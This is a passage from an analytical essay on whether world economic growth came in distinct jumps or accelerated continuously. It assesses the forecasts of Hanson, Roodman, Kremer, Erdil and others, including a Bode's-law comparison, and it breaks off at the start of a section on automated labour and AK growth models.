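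This argument rests on ignorance, so it assumes nothing about whether growth has an end and gives no probability. Davidson applies it to both faster growth and stagnation, and finds both plausible. He puts the probability of growth above 30 percent a year by 2100 at more than 10 percent, but he bases that estimate on separate judgements about AI. In the survey of long-run growth he cites, every expert was 90 percent sure that output per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average until 2100. But the survey included growth data only for 1900 to 2000, and it didn't cover outcomes the experts considered less than 10 percent likely.

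Erdil's model can be extended to include the doubt about whether a jump is coming at all. Suppose a forecaster at the start of the industrial mode had used Laplace's 75 percent as the probability that one was coming. The chance that the first ten doublings pass without a jump is (16.4 / 26.4)², or 39 percent, if one is coming, and 100 percent if none is. By Bayes' rule, ten doublings without a jump therefore reduce the 75 percent to 54 percent. The chance of a jump within the next five doublings, or about a century, is then 16 percent, compared with 29 percent if a jump is assumed to be coming. If the forecaster had started from 50 percent, the chance would be 8 percent.

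Adding this doubt also narrows the gap between Erdil and Hanson. If modes last for similar numbers of doublings, as the normal distribution implies, ten doublings without a jump are stronger evidence that no jump is coming, even though any jump that does come may be near. The 75 percent therefore falls to 36, and the chance of a jump within five doublings drops from 70 percent to about 25.

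## Did growth jump, or did it accelerate continuously?

Every forecast of the next jump assumes that there were earlier ones. If growth sped up gradually instead, then foraging, farming and industry are labels for stretches of a single curve, and there are no jump factors to extrapolate. In the main model of this kind, the economy grows faster as it gets bigger:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is the size of the economy (or of the population), s is a constant, and B sets how strongly the growth rate responds to size. When B is 0, the growth rate doesn't depend on size, so growth is exponential. When B is 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Growth with B above 0 is called hyperbolic.

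Under this model, growth accelerated throughout the farming era, so the doubling time of 900 years would be only an average. With B at 0.55, Roodman's estimate, the growth rate rises by 46 percent each time the economy doubles, so it would have risen about 17-fold over the era's 7.5 doublings.

### Why any B above 0 leads to infinity

Suppose B is 1 and the economy takes 20 years to double. The next doubling takes 10 years, the one after that 5, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years, so the economy reaches infinite size on a definite date.

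The same thing happens more slowly for smaller values of B. Each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. That ratio is below 1 whenever B is above 0, so the total time is finite:

time to infinity = first doubling time ÷ (1 − 2^(−B))

At B = 0.55 the total is 3.2 times the first doubling, and at B = 0.1 it is 15 times.

Calculus gives a more convenient version. Roodman writes the model as dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), which has the solution

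y = (y₀^(−B) − sBt)^(−1/B)

where y₀ is the starting size. The bracket shrinks to zero, and y becomes infinite, after 1/(B × g) years, where g is the growth rate at the start. With B at 0.55 and growth of 3.5 percent a year, about the current rate, that is 52 years, or the late 2070s.

### More people, more ideas

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot first drew attention to this result in 1960. They fitted the model to 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years, found a B of about 1, and announced that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The date was evidently a joke, but the argument was serious. Crowding slows the growth of animal populations because animals compete for food, but people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might cope better with its environment.

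For decades the forecast seemed to be doing well, and in 1987 Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. In 1990 there were 5.3 billion people, compared with about 5.0 billion on the 1960 curve. But the population growth rate had peaked in 1968, at 2.1 percent a year. By 1990 the curve implied growth of 2.7 percent a year, while actual growth had averaged 1.8 percent over the previous decade. Population can stay above a hyperbolic curve long after population growth has stopped accelerating, so a good fit to past totals is weak evidence that the acceleration will continue.

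Kremer supplied an economic explanation in 1993. His simplest model has three steps:

1. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Technology therefore improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people.
2. Better technology raises incomes, and population then grows until incomes fall back to subsistence. Because land is limited, extra people add less and less output. If land's share of output is a third, technology that is 1 percent better supports about 3 percent more people.
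3. Population growth is therefore proportional to the growth of technology, which is proportional to population. This gives B = 1.

The result holds under some changes to the assumptions. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology, rather than a fixed percentage, B falls to about 2/3, which still leads to infinity. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with each other and found that those that started with more people later had faster growth in both technology and population. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on fitting a curve to world history. But it supports only the link between population and invention, which could exist even if growth also jumped.

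### Adding random shocks

Roodman's model includes a random shock to the economy at every moment, so it can represent events like the Black Death and the fall of Rome, which a smooth curve can't. Each shock also affects later growth, because a smaller economy grows more slowly. Roodman fitted the model to world product from 10,000 BC to 2019 and estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from the 2019 economy, the model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output and a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that output never becomes infinite. That absurdly small probability assumes that the form of the model is correct.

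The estimate of B doesn't depend much on the starting date or on how often the years since 1950 are sampled. Other choices gave values between 0.43 and 0.63. Raising or lowering all the historical figures by their estimated errors, which are largest for the earliest dates, moved the median date by only three or four years.

Chance greatly affects the timing, though. Roodman ran the fitted model forward from 10,000 BC twenty times. In one run the economy exploded by 3000 BC, and in others it hadn't done so by AD 5000. The model is compatible with an industrial revolution in almost any era, so it is hard to refute by citing the eighteenth-century date of the real one.

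Roodman ran a better test by fitting the model only to data up to 1700 and simulating the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95 percent of the simulations. That is a two-sided p value of about 0.1, which would be weak evidence on its own. But output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though Roodman refitted the model each time to include growth up to the previous date. If the model were right, three values this high in a row would occur somewhere among his 14 test dates only about 1 percent of the time.

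In the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman concluded that accelerations may be best seen as episodic. The run of high values shows that successive shocks were not independent. A jump would produce that pattern, but so would any lasting influence on growth, such as a century of unusually good institutions. Christiano prefers the second explanation, in which growth accelerates noisily and good and bad periods tend to persist.

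### Growth before 1700

Both sides agree that growth rose sharply around the industrial revolution, but they disagree about the preceding millennia. If Kremer is right, growth should already have been rising then. Garfinkel tested this in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* by relating the population growth rate to population in data up to 1700. His confidence interval for B was about −0.2 to 0.5.

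This result counts against Kremer's simplest model, in which B is 1, but only weakly against hyperbolic growth in general, because a B of 0.3 lies well inside the interval and would still lead to infinity in finite time. The top of the interval is also close to Roodman's estimate of 0.55. Roodman objected that the important question is whether B is above 0, and Garfinkel agreed. Garfinkel also gives his own regression little weight because the early population figures are so unreliable.

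The figures in Kremer's own table show why the result is ambiguous. The growth rates below are averages calculated from his populations.

| Period | Population at start (millions) | Average annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 4000 BC | 4 | 0.009% |
| 4000 BC to AD 1 | 7 | 0.08% |
| AD 1 to 1500 | 170 | 0.06% |
| 1500 to 1800 | 425 | 0.25% |
| 1800 to 1960 | 900 | 0.76% |
| 1960 to 1990 | 3,019 | 1.9% |

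Christiano argues for comparing growth over long periods. If population had always grown as fast as it did between AD 1 and 1500, it would have risen about 450-fold in the ten thousand years before AD 1. In Kremer's table it rose only 42-fold, so growth seems to have accelerated. But all the slow growth came before 4000 BC, when farming was still spreading. From 4000 BC to 1500, population rose 60-fold with no increase in its growth rate, as expected from a farming mode with a constant growth rate. After 1500 the rate climbed in every period, which looks more like continuous acceleration.

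### Parameters, priors and the years after 1500

Christiano accepts that the population figure for AD 1 could easily be wrong by enough to remove any sign of continuous acceleration, and he doesn't claim that the early data favour it. He thinks we should mostly fall back on what we should have believed before seeing the data, and he gives three reasons why that favours the continuous model.

First, Roodman's model has only four free parameters, while each of Hanson's curves has eight. A model with more parameters can fit many more histories, so any particular choice of parameter values was less likely to be right before seeing the data, and a somewhat better fit does not make up for that.

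Christiano also doubts that two sudden changes are inherently more plausible than a steady but noisy rise. He suspects people take the jump model seriously because of a popular sense that the farming and industrial revolutions were distinct events. That sense comes from the same kind of guesswork Garfinkel distrusts in the population figures.

Garfinkel argues that the sources of growth differ so much between eras that one equation is unlikely to cover them all. Human evolution may have been the main source of growth among foragers. Farming economies grew by clearing land, spreading better crops and accumulating animals, while industrial economies have fossil fuels and organised research. He adds that, as far as he can tell, most prominent economic historians favour some kind of transition.

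Christiano replies that a long list of differences makes a sudden change less likely, unless something caused them all to happen together. If finance, energy, education and science each improved at its own pace, the overall change would be gradual. Garfinkel offers the economic historian Robert Allen's account as one possible link. Trade made English wages unusually high, and coal was unusually cheap, so inventing labour-saving machines became profitable. Once steam power and systematic research were established, growth could sustain itself. But this account mainly explains why growth rose after 1800, and Garfinkel accepts that growth had already surged in the centuries before, partly because of trade and crops from the Americas. Christiano responds that this earlier surge is most of what a forecaster would want to predict.

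The third reason is the data since 1500, which Christiano thinks are the only data Garfinkel trusts. Three exponentials fit them very badly, because growth rose over several centuries instead of switching from one rate to another. Garfinkel answers that a real transition needn't look like a sum of exponentials, especially when it spreads from country to country. He also considers the figures for 1500 to 1800 rough, and thinks the arrival of American crops was a one-off event that could make a jump look gradual.

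The theoretical arguments are also split. Roodman shows that if technology, capital and population all depend on output, steady growth is essentially impossible in standard models unless the economist assumes that something important grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. Otherwise, growth either accelerates or dies away. He knows of no comparably simple equations that produce jumps. Garfinkel points to two-sector models in which industry overtakes farming once technology reaches a certain level. These models show that a jump is possible, but they were built to explain a past one.

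### England

The English economy is a good test because industry started there and the records go back a long way. Ege Erdil, whose model of growth phases supplied the dates in the previous section, defended distinct transitions in the discussion of his essay. Christiano challenged him with estimates of English output, in which growth averaged 0.6 percent a year from 1476 to 1781 and about 2 percent from then until the early 1900s.

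The second rate looks like an industrial revolution, but the first is far too fast for Hanson's farming mode. At 0.6 percent a year, output doubles every 116 years and rises about sixfold over the whole period. With Hanson's farming-era doubling time of 900 years, it would have risen by about a quarter. Christiano asked whether the transition had already happened by 1476. If it had, it came three centuries before the steam engine transformed industry, and if it hadn't, a farming economy could grow several times as fast as Hanson's farming mode allows.

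Growth varied within both periods. It was closer to 1 percent a year around 1781 and passed 3 percent in the twentieth century, so even the step from 0.6 to 2 percent was gradual.

Erdil had placed the transition between the early seventeenth century and around the end of the Napoleonic Wars, partly because the trend in output per person shows a clear break in the middle of the seventeenth century. The break doesn't appear in total output, and Erdil thought the English Civil War might have caused it. He conceded that the English figures favour a smoother model and that the evidence was less clear than he had believed.

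The newer British figures that Clancy uses are more compatible with a break. They show almost no growth in output per person before the middle of the seventeenth century, so much of the early growth in total output probably came from a rising population, partly as it recovered from the plague. Growth in output per person could therefore have had a fairly definite start even though growth in total output accelerated smoothly. But Hanson's doubling times are for total output, so Christiano's figures are more relevant here.

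England was also only a small part of the world economy. Garfinkel notes that China had perhaps thirty times as many people as Britain and made very little technological progress during the industrial revolution, which seems odd if more people mean more ideas. Kremer's model doesn't predict that the largest country will lead, since ideas can spread across borders, but it can't explain why Britain did. If growth jumped in one region, world growth could still appear to accelerate smoothly as that region gradually became a larger share of the world economy. But growth was gradual in England too, which counts against that explanation.

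The case for a jump is stronger for the move to farming. Christiano accepts in principle that growth could change abruptly when farmed food overtakes foraged food. If the move to farming was a jump but the second change was part of a continuous acceleration, the series contains only one jump. A single jump gives no information about how much jumps vary, so the intervals calculated from two jumps would have no basis.

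### The slowdown since 1960

Growth over the past six decades is the strongest evidence against the hyperbolic model. In Roodman's tests, actual output falls further down the range of simulated values at each successive date after 1960. The median date at which his model predicts infinite output has also moved later, from 2031 with data up to 2000 to 2047 with data up to 2019. With De Long's figures up to 2000, the median date was 2022, which has already passed.

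The model predicts growth from the size of the economy and does not use its recent growth rate. Starting from 2019, it projects infinite output in 2047, 28 years later. With B at 0.55 and no shocks, an economy 28 years from that point should be growing by about 6.5 percent a year, but the world economy was growing by less than 4 percent in 2019. Starting from the current growth rate therefore gives a date in the late 2070s.

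Falling birth rates explain part of the gap. Kremer also built a more general model in which people have fewer children once incomes are high enough, so population growth eventually declines. New ideas then make people richer without increasing the population, which weakens the feedback from ideas to people. This change makes the theory fit recent history, but it also removes Kremer's reason for expecting growth to keep accelerating.

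Growth in the richest countries is another difficulty for the hyperbolic model. Roodman notes that American output per person has grown steadily at about 1.7 percent a year since 1820. When Erdil raised this objection, Christiano answered with British figures, which show output per person roughly doubling in the nineteenth century and rising fivefold in the twentieth. That is an acceleration, but only about half as large as he would expect from a hyperbolic model.

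The slowdown is a smaller problem for the growth-mode model, which predicts steady growth between jumps. But the model doesn't predict a decline, and Hanson's preferred CES curve has also overestimated recent growth. The slowdown fits better with a third possibility that Garfinkel mentions, in which each era begins with a breakthrough and growth then slows until the next one. In that case, the industrial growth rate was never constant, and there may be no single doubling time from which to start a forecast.

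The weight the slowdown deserves depends on how long a pause must last to count as evidence against the hyperbolic model. This one has lasted six decades, and the model predicts that the growth rate should have more than doubled in that time. Roodman points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and he can't tell whether this one is permanent. Erdil gave a 20 percent chance that growth hasn't actually slowed, because inflation is hard to measure when goods keep changing.

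### What the dispute changes

Nobody in the debate expects infinite output. Roodman takes infinity as a sign that the model omits something that becomes important as growth speeds up, such as the time it takes to adopt new ideas or the supply of natural resources. When he added resources that economic activity depletes, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed. He still thinks some kind of economic explosion will happen again if the long-run pattern continues.

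Roodman doesn't think explosive growth is much less likely if past growth came in jumps rather than accelerating continuously. In Hanson's next growth mode, the economy would double in days or weeks, and if another jump followed, growth would soon approach the same physical limits. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky also considers an explosion this century plausible under either model, although the case is somewhat weaker if growth came in separate modes.

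Garfinkel concludes in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that there is less reason to expect an explosion in growth than people might suppose. If the industrial revolution was a one-off change, there is no long-standing trend towards faster growth, and another acceleration would need a new cause.

These positions are compatible, since an event can be plausible without being nearly certain. But the probability depends heavily on the choice of model. Roodman's model makes an explosion this century almost certain, while the model that counted doublings and allowed for the possibility that no jump is coming gives a 16 percent chance of a jump within a century. Someone who gave Roodman's model a 20 percent chance of being right, and otherwise accepted the 16 percent, would get a probability of about 33 percent. Most of that would come from Roodman's model, which has overestimated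 growth for sixty years.

There would also be more warning of an explosion under continuous acceleration than under a jump. With B at 0.55, continuous acceleration would bring growth to 7 percent a year about 26 years before the model's output became infinite, and the economy would be doubling every year 2.6 years before that date. In Hanson's example of a jump, growth goes from ordinary to unprecedented in about six years. World growth is now around 3.5 percent and has not been rising, so an explosion in the next ten years would be very hard to reconcile with continuous acceleration, but a jump could still produce one.

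## Is the extrapolation numerology?

Even if growth did jump twice, Hanson's forecast of a third jump could still be numerology. Numerology here means finding a pattern in a few numbers, with a lot of freedom over which numbers to use, and treating it as a law without an explanation for it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) called Hanson's argument interesting but "just numerology", because the commenter saw no physical reason for the pattern to continue and thought the past changes were only loosely related.

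Sympathetic readers have had milder doubts. Hal Finney, whom Hanson quotes in the mailing-list message *Singularity*, described an early version of the work as "curve fitting" that suggested a two-year doubling time within a few decades.

### Can two transitions establish a law?

Brian Holtz objected in more detail in the discussion of Erdil's essay. Human history contains only two of these transitions, so Holtz asked how anyone could assume that they belong to a longer series, let alone one that follows a simple formula. He thought the word "phase" encouraged people to imagine a single underlying process, and he preferred "epochs" or "periods" because the three stretches of history might be largely unrelated. The same objection applies to the term "growth mode".

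Holtz also compared Hanson with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who extrapolates many technological trends, each with dozens of data points. If Kurzweil's method is naive, Holtz asked, how much confidence can two data points justify? Erdil replied that Kurzweil's trends are for individual technologies and have only a tenuous connection to the whole economy, while Hanson looks directly at past economic transitions. That is a good reason to prefer Hanson's cases, but two are still too few to establish a law.

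Erdil accepts that forecasters can't simply assume the series will continue. But they need some model, and they can't assume that growth will stay at its present rate forever either. In many standard economic models, productivity grows at a constant average rate, with random shocks around it. Erdil considers this a worse model than his own, because the average rate has changed so much over thousands of years. A model with separate phases fits history far better, though it needs two or three extra parameters.

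This is a good argument against assuming constant growth forever, but a weaker one against assuming it for the next few decades. Only two of the roughly 26 doublings of world product on record ended in a jump, so someone who predicted before each doubling that the current mode would continue would have been right about 24 times. Erdil's own model gives an 86 percent chance that the industrial mode will last at least two more doublings, or about 40 years, so the two approaches mostly agree over that period.

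Someone can also reject constant growth without predicting a third jump like the first two. Erdil didn't claim otherwise, and he told Holtz that he didn't treat his model's output as unquestionable. He defended the general approach of Hanson's paper but thought its methodology was poor.

### Which changes count as jumps?

Someone free to choose among history's many turning points will eventually find a pattern. Hanson raises this objection himself in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, where he lists the origins of the universe, life, animals, humans, farming, industry and computers, and asks whether they are "arbitrary markers, chosen from thousands". He thinks not, because most of them separate one exponential growth mode from another. In *IEEE Spectrum*, he leaves out fire, writing, computers and plastics because innovations like these didn't change the growth rate of their era.

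This is a reasonable criterion, and for recent millennia it answers much of the objection. To add the printing press to the series, someone would have to show that growth became many times faster and stayed that way, not just that the press was important.

The criterion works less well for foraging, because Hanson's series has only two population figures before 10,000 BC. If language or cooking had made the population grow ten times faster, the data might not show it. Farming is therefore the first jump recent enough to see in the series, but earlier ones may have occurred.

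Other researchers have extrapolated from a series of historical steps and reached different conclusions. Hanson cites Jesse Ausubel and Perrin Meyer, who speculated in 1994 about an "information" pulse that would raise world population about tenfold. They followed a tradition of depicting population history as a few great surges, each of which, according to some writers, ended in rough stability. A tenfold rise in population would be an enormous change, but it is a very different forecast from an economy that doubles every month.

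### How the pattern changed in three weeks

Hanson's revisions in 2000 show how much the pattern depended on his choice of data. In the abstract he posted on 22 March, he wrote that each of the last two modes had grown over a hundred times faster than the one before. He had to limit the claim to the last two because the jump to foraging from the extra early mode in his CES curve was only about tenfold. In the March version of the sum of exponentials, as quoted in a reader's reply to him, the jump factors were roughly 4, 160, 15 and 4.

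By 12 April, Hanson had replaced the early population figures, and the tenfold jump had disappeared from the CES curve. He had also added the growth of animal brains, and wrote that if this counted as an earlier mode, every mode had grown over a hundred times faster than the one before it. Both changes, made within three weeks, brought the series closer to the pattern.

Newer research gave Hanson a good reason to change the data, and there is no sign that he chose the new figures to improve the pattern. But with the March data, repeating each of the three jumps in the CES curve would have given next doubling times of 16 days, 16 days and seven months, compared with 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks in the May draft.

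### Brains, genomes and the universe

More jumps would strengthen a series of two, but human economic history has no others on record. Hanson therefore looked further back, where he had to measure the growth of something other than the economy.

He calculated the 34-million-year doubling time for brains from two trends in the fossil record since about 550 million years ago. The mass of the largest animal had doubled about every 70 million years. Brain volume, relative to body volume raised to the power 2/3, had doubled about every 50 million years. Multiplying the two trends together gives total brain size, and the doublings add up:

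doublings per million years = 1/50 + (2/3)/70 ≈ 0.0295

The largest animal brain therefore doubled in size about every 34 million years, while the foraging figure measures growth in the human population. Hanson included brains because he thought an economy like ours had to wait for a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain, but that doesn't make the two growth rates comparable. The largest brains today belong to sperm whales and are several times the size of ours.

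The 170-fold jump from brains to foraging arises largely because Hanson switches from measuring brain size to measuring population just as humans appear. Human brain size very roughly doubled over the two million years of foraging. If he had kept measuring brain size, the doubling time would have fallen from 34 million years to about two million, a jump of only 17-fold.

Extending the series further back requires more choices. The factor of 300 that Hanson used in 2004 for the jump from the universe to brains implies that the universe doubled in size about every 10 billion years. That is roughly how long distances between galaxies would take to double at today's rate of expansion. Volume would double in a third of the time, which would reduce the jump factor to about 100. It is hard to say whether distance or volume is more comparable to the size of a brain or a harvest. The expansion also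 wasn't steady, since gravity slowed it for billions of years before it began to speed up.

The universe also does not fit Hanson's other pattern, that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. In IEEE Spectrum, he dates this era from shortly after the big bang to the first animals, or about 13 billion years. With a doubling time of 10 billion years, the era had little more than one doubling, compared with 16 for brains, nine for foraging and seven for farming.

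Hanson later included genome growth. Alexei Sharov and Richard Gordon estimated in *Life Before Earth* (2013) that the functional part of the most complex genomes doubled about every 376 million years. At that rate, brains grew only 11 times faster than genomes, far below the range of 60 to 250 that Hanson gave in 2008. Sharov and Gordon also traced their curve back to a single genetic letter and concluded that life began nearly 10 billion years ago, about twice the age of the Earth. It is more likely that genomes didn't always grow at the same rate, though life may have come from elsewhere.

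Erdil also appealed to events before humans, but he chose the origin of life, which he considers probably the most significant transition in the history of the universe. This example suggests that great transitions aren't unusual, but it has no jump factor, and Hanson's 2008 list of eras leaves it out.

Hanson described the eras before humans as very speculative. Including them mainly makes the forecast look more precise, since adding brain growth as a third jump narrows the 95 percent interval for the next doubling time from millions of years to about eight years. That narrowing is justified only if brains and economies grow by the same law, which is in dispute.

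### A rule about cycles

Hanson later reported another pattern, in which each growth mode has a characteristic cycle that lasts a quarter to a third of its doubling time. The last column of the table is calculated from his figures.

| Mode | Doubling time | Cycle | Cycle as a share of the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | Ice ages, 100,000 years | 40% |
| Farming | 1,000 years | Rise and fall of empires, 200 to 300 years | 20 to 30% |
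| Industry | 15 years | Business cycle, 5 years | 33% |

If the pattern continued, a mode with a doubling time of a month would have a cycle of about a week. Hanson said he had no idea why the pattern existed and that his forecasts were very rough guesses, but he thought the pattern was worth noting.

One reader called combining weak clues like these "cherry picking coincidences". Hanson replied that he couldn't be cherry-picking because he was reporting every big correlation he could see. But a person who compares many quantities will notice the ones that match and probably forget the rest, so an honest list of every pattern found can still contain only coincidences.

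There were other cycles to choose from. Economists have described cycles of three or four years in inventories, around nine years in investment, around 20 years in construction and around 50 years in technology. During the first half of the foraging era, ice ages came about every 41,000 years, only 16 percent of the foraging doubling time. That doubling time is so uncertain that the 100,000-year cycle could be several times its length.

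A rough calculation shows how much this freedom matters. Suppose a cycle could last anywhere from 1 to 100 percent of a doubling time, with all values equally likely on a log scale. Three cycles picked at random would have shares as close together as 40, 25 and 33 percent only about 3 percent of the time. But with five possible cycles for each mode, there are 125 ways to choose one from each, and on average three or four of those combinations would match this well by chance.

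The pattern also has no obvious cause. One reader suggested that if a new mode sped up every part of the economy equally, its cycles would shorten in proportion to its doubling time. That could explain business cycles, and perhaps empires. But slow changes in the Earth's orbit set the timing of the ice ages, so that timing can't have depended on how fast foragers multiplied. Another reader pointed out that, for the rule to hold in this case, the ice ages would have to control forager growth. They would also have to do so in a way that fitted the series of jumps.

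Hanson mentioned another pattern, that the typical group size in each mode is roughly the square of the one before: 30 people for foragers, 1,000 for farmers and a million for industry. The next group would be a trillion people, more than a hundred times the world's present population. For farming, this rule uses a village-sized group, while the cycle rule uses empires.

### Bode's law

Astronomers faced a similar question about the planets' distances from the Sun. Johann Titius published a simple rule for them in 1766, and Johann Bode soon made it famous. The rule starts with the numbers 0, 3, 6, 12, 24 and so on, doubling after the 3. Adding 4 to each number and dividing the sum by 10 gives roughly the planets' distances, measured in multiples of the Earth's distance from the Sun.

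| Body | Distance by the rule | Actual distance | Year of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 | Ancient |
| Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 | Ancient |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 | – |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 | Ancient |
| Ceres | 2.8 | 2.77 | 1801 |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 | Ancient |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.58 | Ancient |
| Uranus | 19.6 | 19.2 | 1781 |
| Neptune | 38.8 | 30.1 | 1846 |

When Titius published the rule in 1766, it fitted six planets, but it left an empty place between Mars and Jupiter and treated Mercury as a special case, because the doubling begins only with Venus. A sceptic at the time could reasonably have called it numerology. But William Herschel then discovered Uranus within about 2 percent of the next distance in the series, and 20 years later Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres in the gap. Neptune, however, is much closer to the Sun than the rule predicted.

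Two later papers in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* used Bode's law to examine how to tell a real pattern from a coincidence. In *A Subjective Evaluation of Bode's Law*, I. J. Good (1969) compared how probable the observed distances would be under a rule like Bode's and under random spacing. He also considered how plausible the rule was to begin with, given its simplicity, and concluded that the evidence favoured a real pattern. In *Does an Observed Sequence of Numbers Follow a Simple Rule?*, Bradley Efron (1971) objected to Good's choice of random spacing. The gaps between planets tend to widen with distance from the Sun, and a fair alternative should include that tendency. When Efron included it, most of the evidence for Bode's law disappeared.

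Ceres illustrates Efron's point. Someone who had never heard of Bode's law, but knew that the gaps between planets widened, might have guessed that a missing planet between Mars and Jupiter would lie at the geometric mean of their distances. That gives 2.81, almost as close to the true value of 2.77 as Bode's 2.8. So the rule could successfully predict Ceres's distance without being right.

### The same questions about growth

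Hanson's pattern should also be compared with a fair alternative, in which the two jumps are unrelated but both large, since everyone agrees that growth became much faster and people only call large changes jumps. Suppose each jump factor is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 3 and 3,000 on a log scale. The factors of 222 and 50 differ by a factor of 4.4, and two unrelated jumps would be at least that close about 38 percent of the time. For the CES factors of 246 and 144, the figure is about 15 percent. The similarity of the two jumps is therefore very weak evidence of a law, even before considering errors in the doubling times.

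Continuous acceleration would also produce this pattern. If growth speeds up by a fixed percentage with each doubling of the economy, as in Roodman's model without shocks, we could divide the economy's history into eras of eight doublings. With his estimate of 0.55 for B, average growth in each era would be about 21 times as fast as in the one before. Someone looking only at the averages would find equal jump factors and equal numbers of doublings, even though there were no jumps.

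The forecast also depends on the rule chosen for continuing the series. One rule is that every jump multiplies the growth rate by the same factor, about 105, which is off by a factor of 2.1 for each of the two observed jumps. A more arbitrary rule fits slightly better. If each doubling time, in years, is the square root of the previous one, the economy should have doubled every 447 years under farming and every 30 under industry. The actual figures are 900 and 18, so the rule is off by factors of 2.0 and 1.7. It predicts that the next doubling time will be 4.2 years, while the constant-factor rule predicts 62 days.

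The square-root rule isn't credible, because it works only when doubling times are measured in years. If we measured them in days, the rule would predict that the farming economy doubled every 23 years. A constant jump factor is the same in any unit, which is a sound reason to prefer it. But that reason comes from general ideas about what makes a rule sensible, not from the three doubling times, which fit the square-root rule at least as well.

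Hanson suggests that new modes depend on the size of the economy. This would help explain when jumps happen, but not why each new mode should be about a hundred times faster than the last.

### What was predicted in advance?

Astronomers could check three predictions of Bode's law. Two were close, and the third, for Neptune, failed. Hanson found his pattern after both jumps had happened, so it has no comparable record. Using the first jump to predict the second gives a doubling time of 4 years for the industrial economy, when the actual figure was 18. That error is larger than the one for Neptune that discredited Bode's law.

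In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson compared his model with new archaeological evidence. One reader hoped he would announce future tests before seeing the data. Another wondered whether economists had estimated early world product without assuming exponential growth. For the foraging era, they mostly had not, because they had few population figures and assumed a steady growth rate between them.

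Some critics think the forecast is too distant for its author to be shown wrong. That is largely true of its timing, since the sample dates span two centuries. If nothing happens by 2100, Hanson's supporters could still reasonably say that the industrial mode is lasting a few more doublings.

The forecast of the jump's size could fail much sooner. Suppose world growth rose to 10 percent a year by the 2040s and stayed there for several decades. The economy would then double about every seven years, a jump factor of only 2.5. Even this boom, the greatest in history, would contradict Hanson's claim that new modes are about a hundred times faster than old ones. Evidence could therefore overturn his claim, although a long period of ordinary growth would leave it untested.

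### Choosing what to compare with

Hanson's method uses what psychologists call the outside view, predicting an outcome from similar past cases instead of from the details of the present one. Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* that this works when there are many similar cases. Students who expect to finish an assignment ten days early usually finish about a day before the deadline, so their record is a good guide to when they will finish the next one. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar ones. He doubts that farming, industry and self-improving AI are similar enough to be treated the same way.

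Yudkowsky also complains of "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the comparison that suits its conclusion. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say that the right comparison was obvious. Hanson compares a future AI transition with farming and industry, and predicts another growth mode. Another writer on LessWrong compared belief in such a transition with past beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly always been wrong, and predicted nothing unusual. Yudkowsky says that if he had to pick, he would choose the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and predict a more radical break than Hanson does.

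*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* argues that the student example doesn't show that extrapolating a trend is reliable when there is no known bias to correct. The students' past record is useful because it corrects their habit of underestimating how long work takes.

Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that any prediction relies on abstractions, and that people should judge these by how well grounded they are and how well they have worked before. By that standard, his comparison has an advantage over the other two, because he is forecasting the world economy's growth, which changed with the jumps to farming and industry. The origin of life gives no growth rate to extrapolate, and the failure of past prophecies is mainly evidence about prophets. But the best available comparison can still be a poor one, and comparisons with farming and industry have no record of predicting later jumps.

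A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that forecasters with too few cases should look for another kind of argument. Another reader replied that those arguments would probably be just as weak, because clever people with detailed reasons have a very poor record of predicting the future. That is a fair reason not to replace Hanson's forecast with a confident story about something else, and to be less certain of any forecast, including his.

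Hanson's defence is more modest than his critics sometimes suggest. In IEEE Spectrum, he writes that we would be fools to expect every pattern to continue, but that it is also "pretty foolish to ignore the patterns we see". This argument justifies studying the two economic jumps, which meet a clear criterion and involve the same quantity before and after. It doesn't work for the ice ages or the expansion of the universe, where I think the charge of numerology is mostly right. It also doesn't justify treating a hundredfold speed-up as a regularity, because two loosely similar jumps don't show that their size was more than a coincidence.

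A sympathetic reader took a similar view in a 1999 mailing-list discussion of Hanson's work, writing that this kind of curve fitting had no strong predictive value but made forecasts based on particular technologies more credible. That seems about right for the possibility of much faster growth, which two past jumps make easier to believe. But nearly all the evidence for a doubling time of weeks would have to come from the technologies.

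## Does a known possible cause make the forecast stronger?

Hanson names machines able to replace almost all human workers as a technology that could make the economy double in weeks or months. If he is right, the forecast doesn't depend on the two past jumps being alike, because a standard growth model gives a doubling time directly.

### Labour from factories

In the Overcoming Bias post on factories, Hanson argues that factories can usually double physical capital within a few weeks to a few months, but the human workforce grows much more slowly. Extra machines are of little use without people to run them, so today's economy has to grow mainly through innovation. If machines could do the workers' jobs, factories could produce labour as well as equipment, and the slow growth of the human workforce would no longer limit the economy.

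Economists call the result an AK model, after its equation:

Y = AK

Y is output per year and K is the stock of capital, which now includes the machines that replace workers. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) interprets A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If people save and invest a share s of output, and a share d of the capital wears out each year, capital grows at the rate sA − d. Output is proportional to capital, so it grows at the same rate, and both double every 0.69 / (sA − d) years.

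Suppose an automated factory could double in a month by doing nothing but copying itself, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year.

1. Doubling every month is a growth rate of 12 × 0.69, or about 8.3 a year. Adding 0.05 for wear gives an A of about 8.4.
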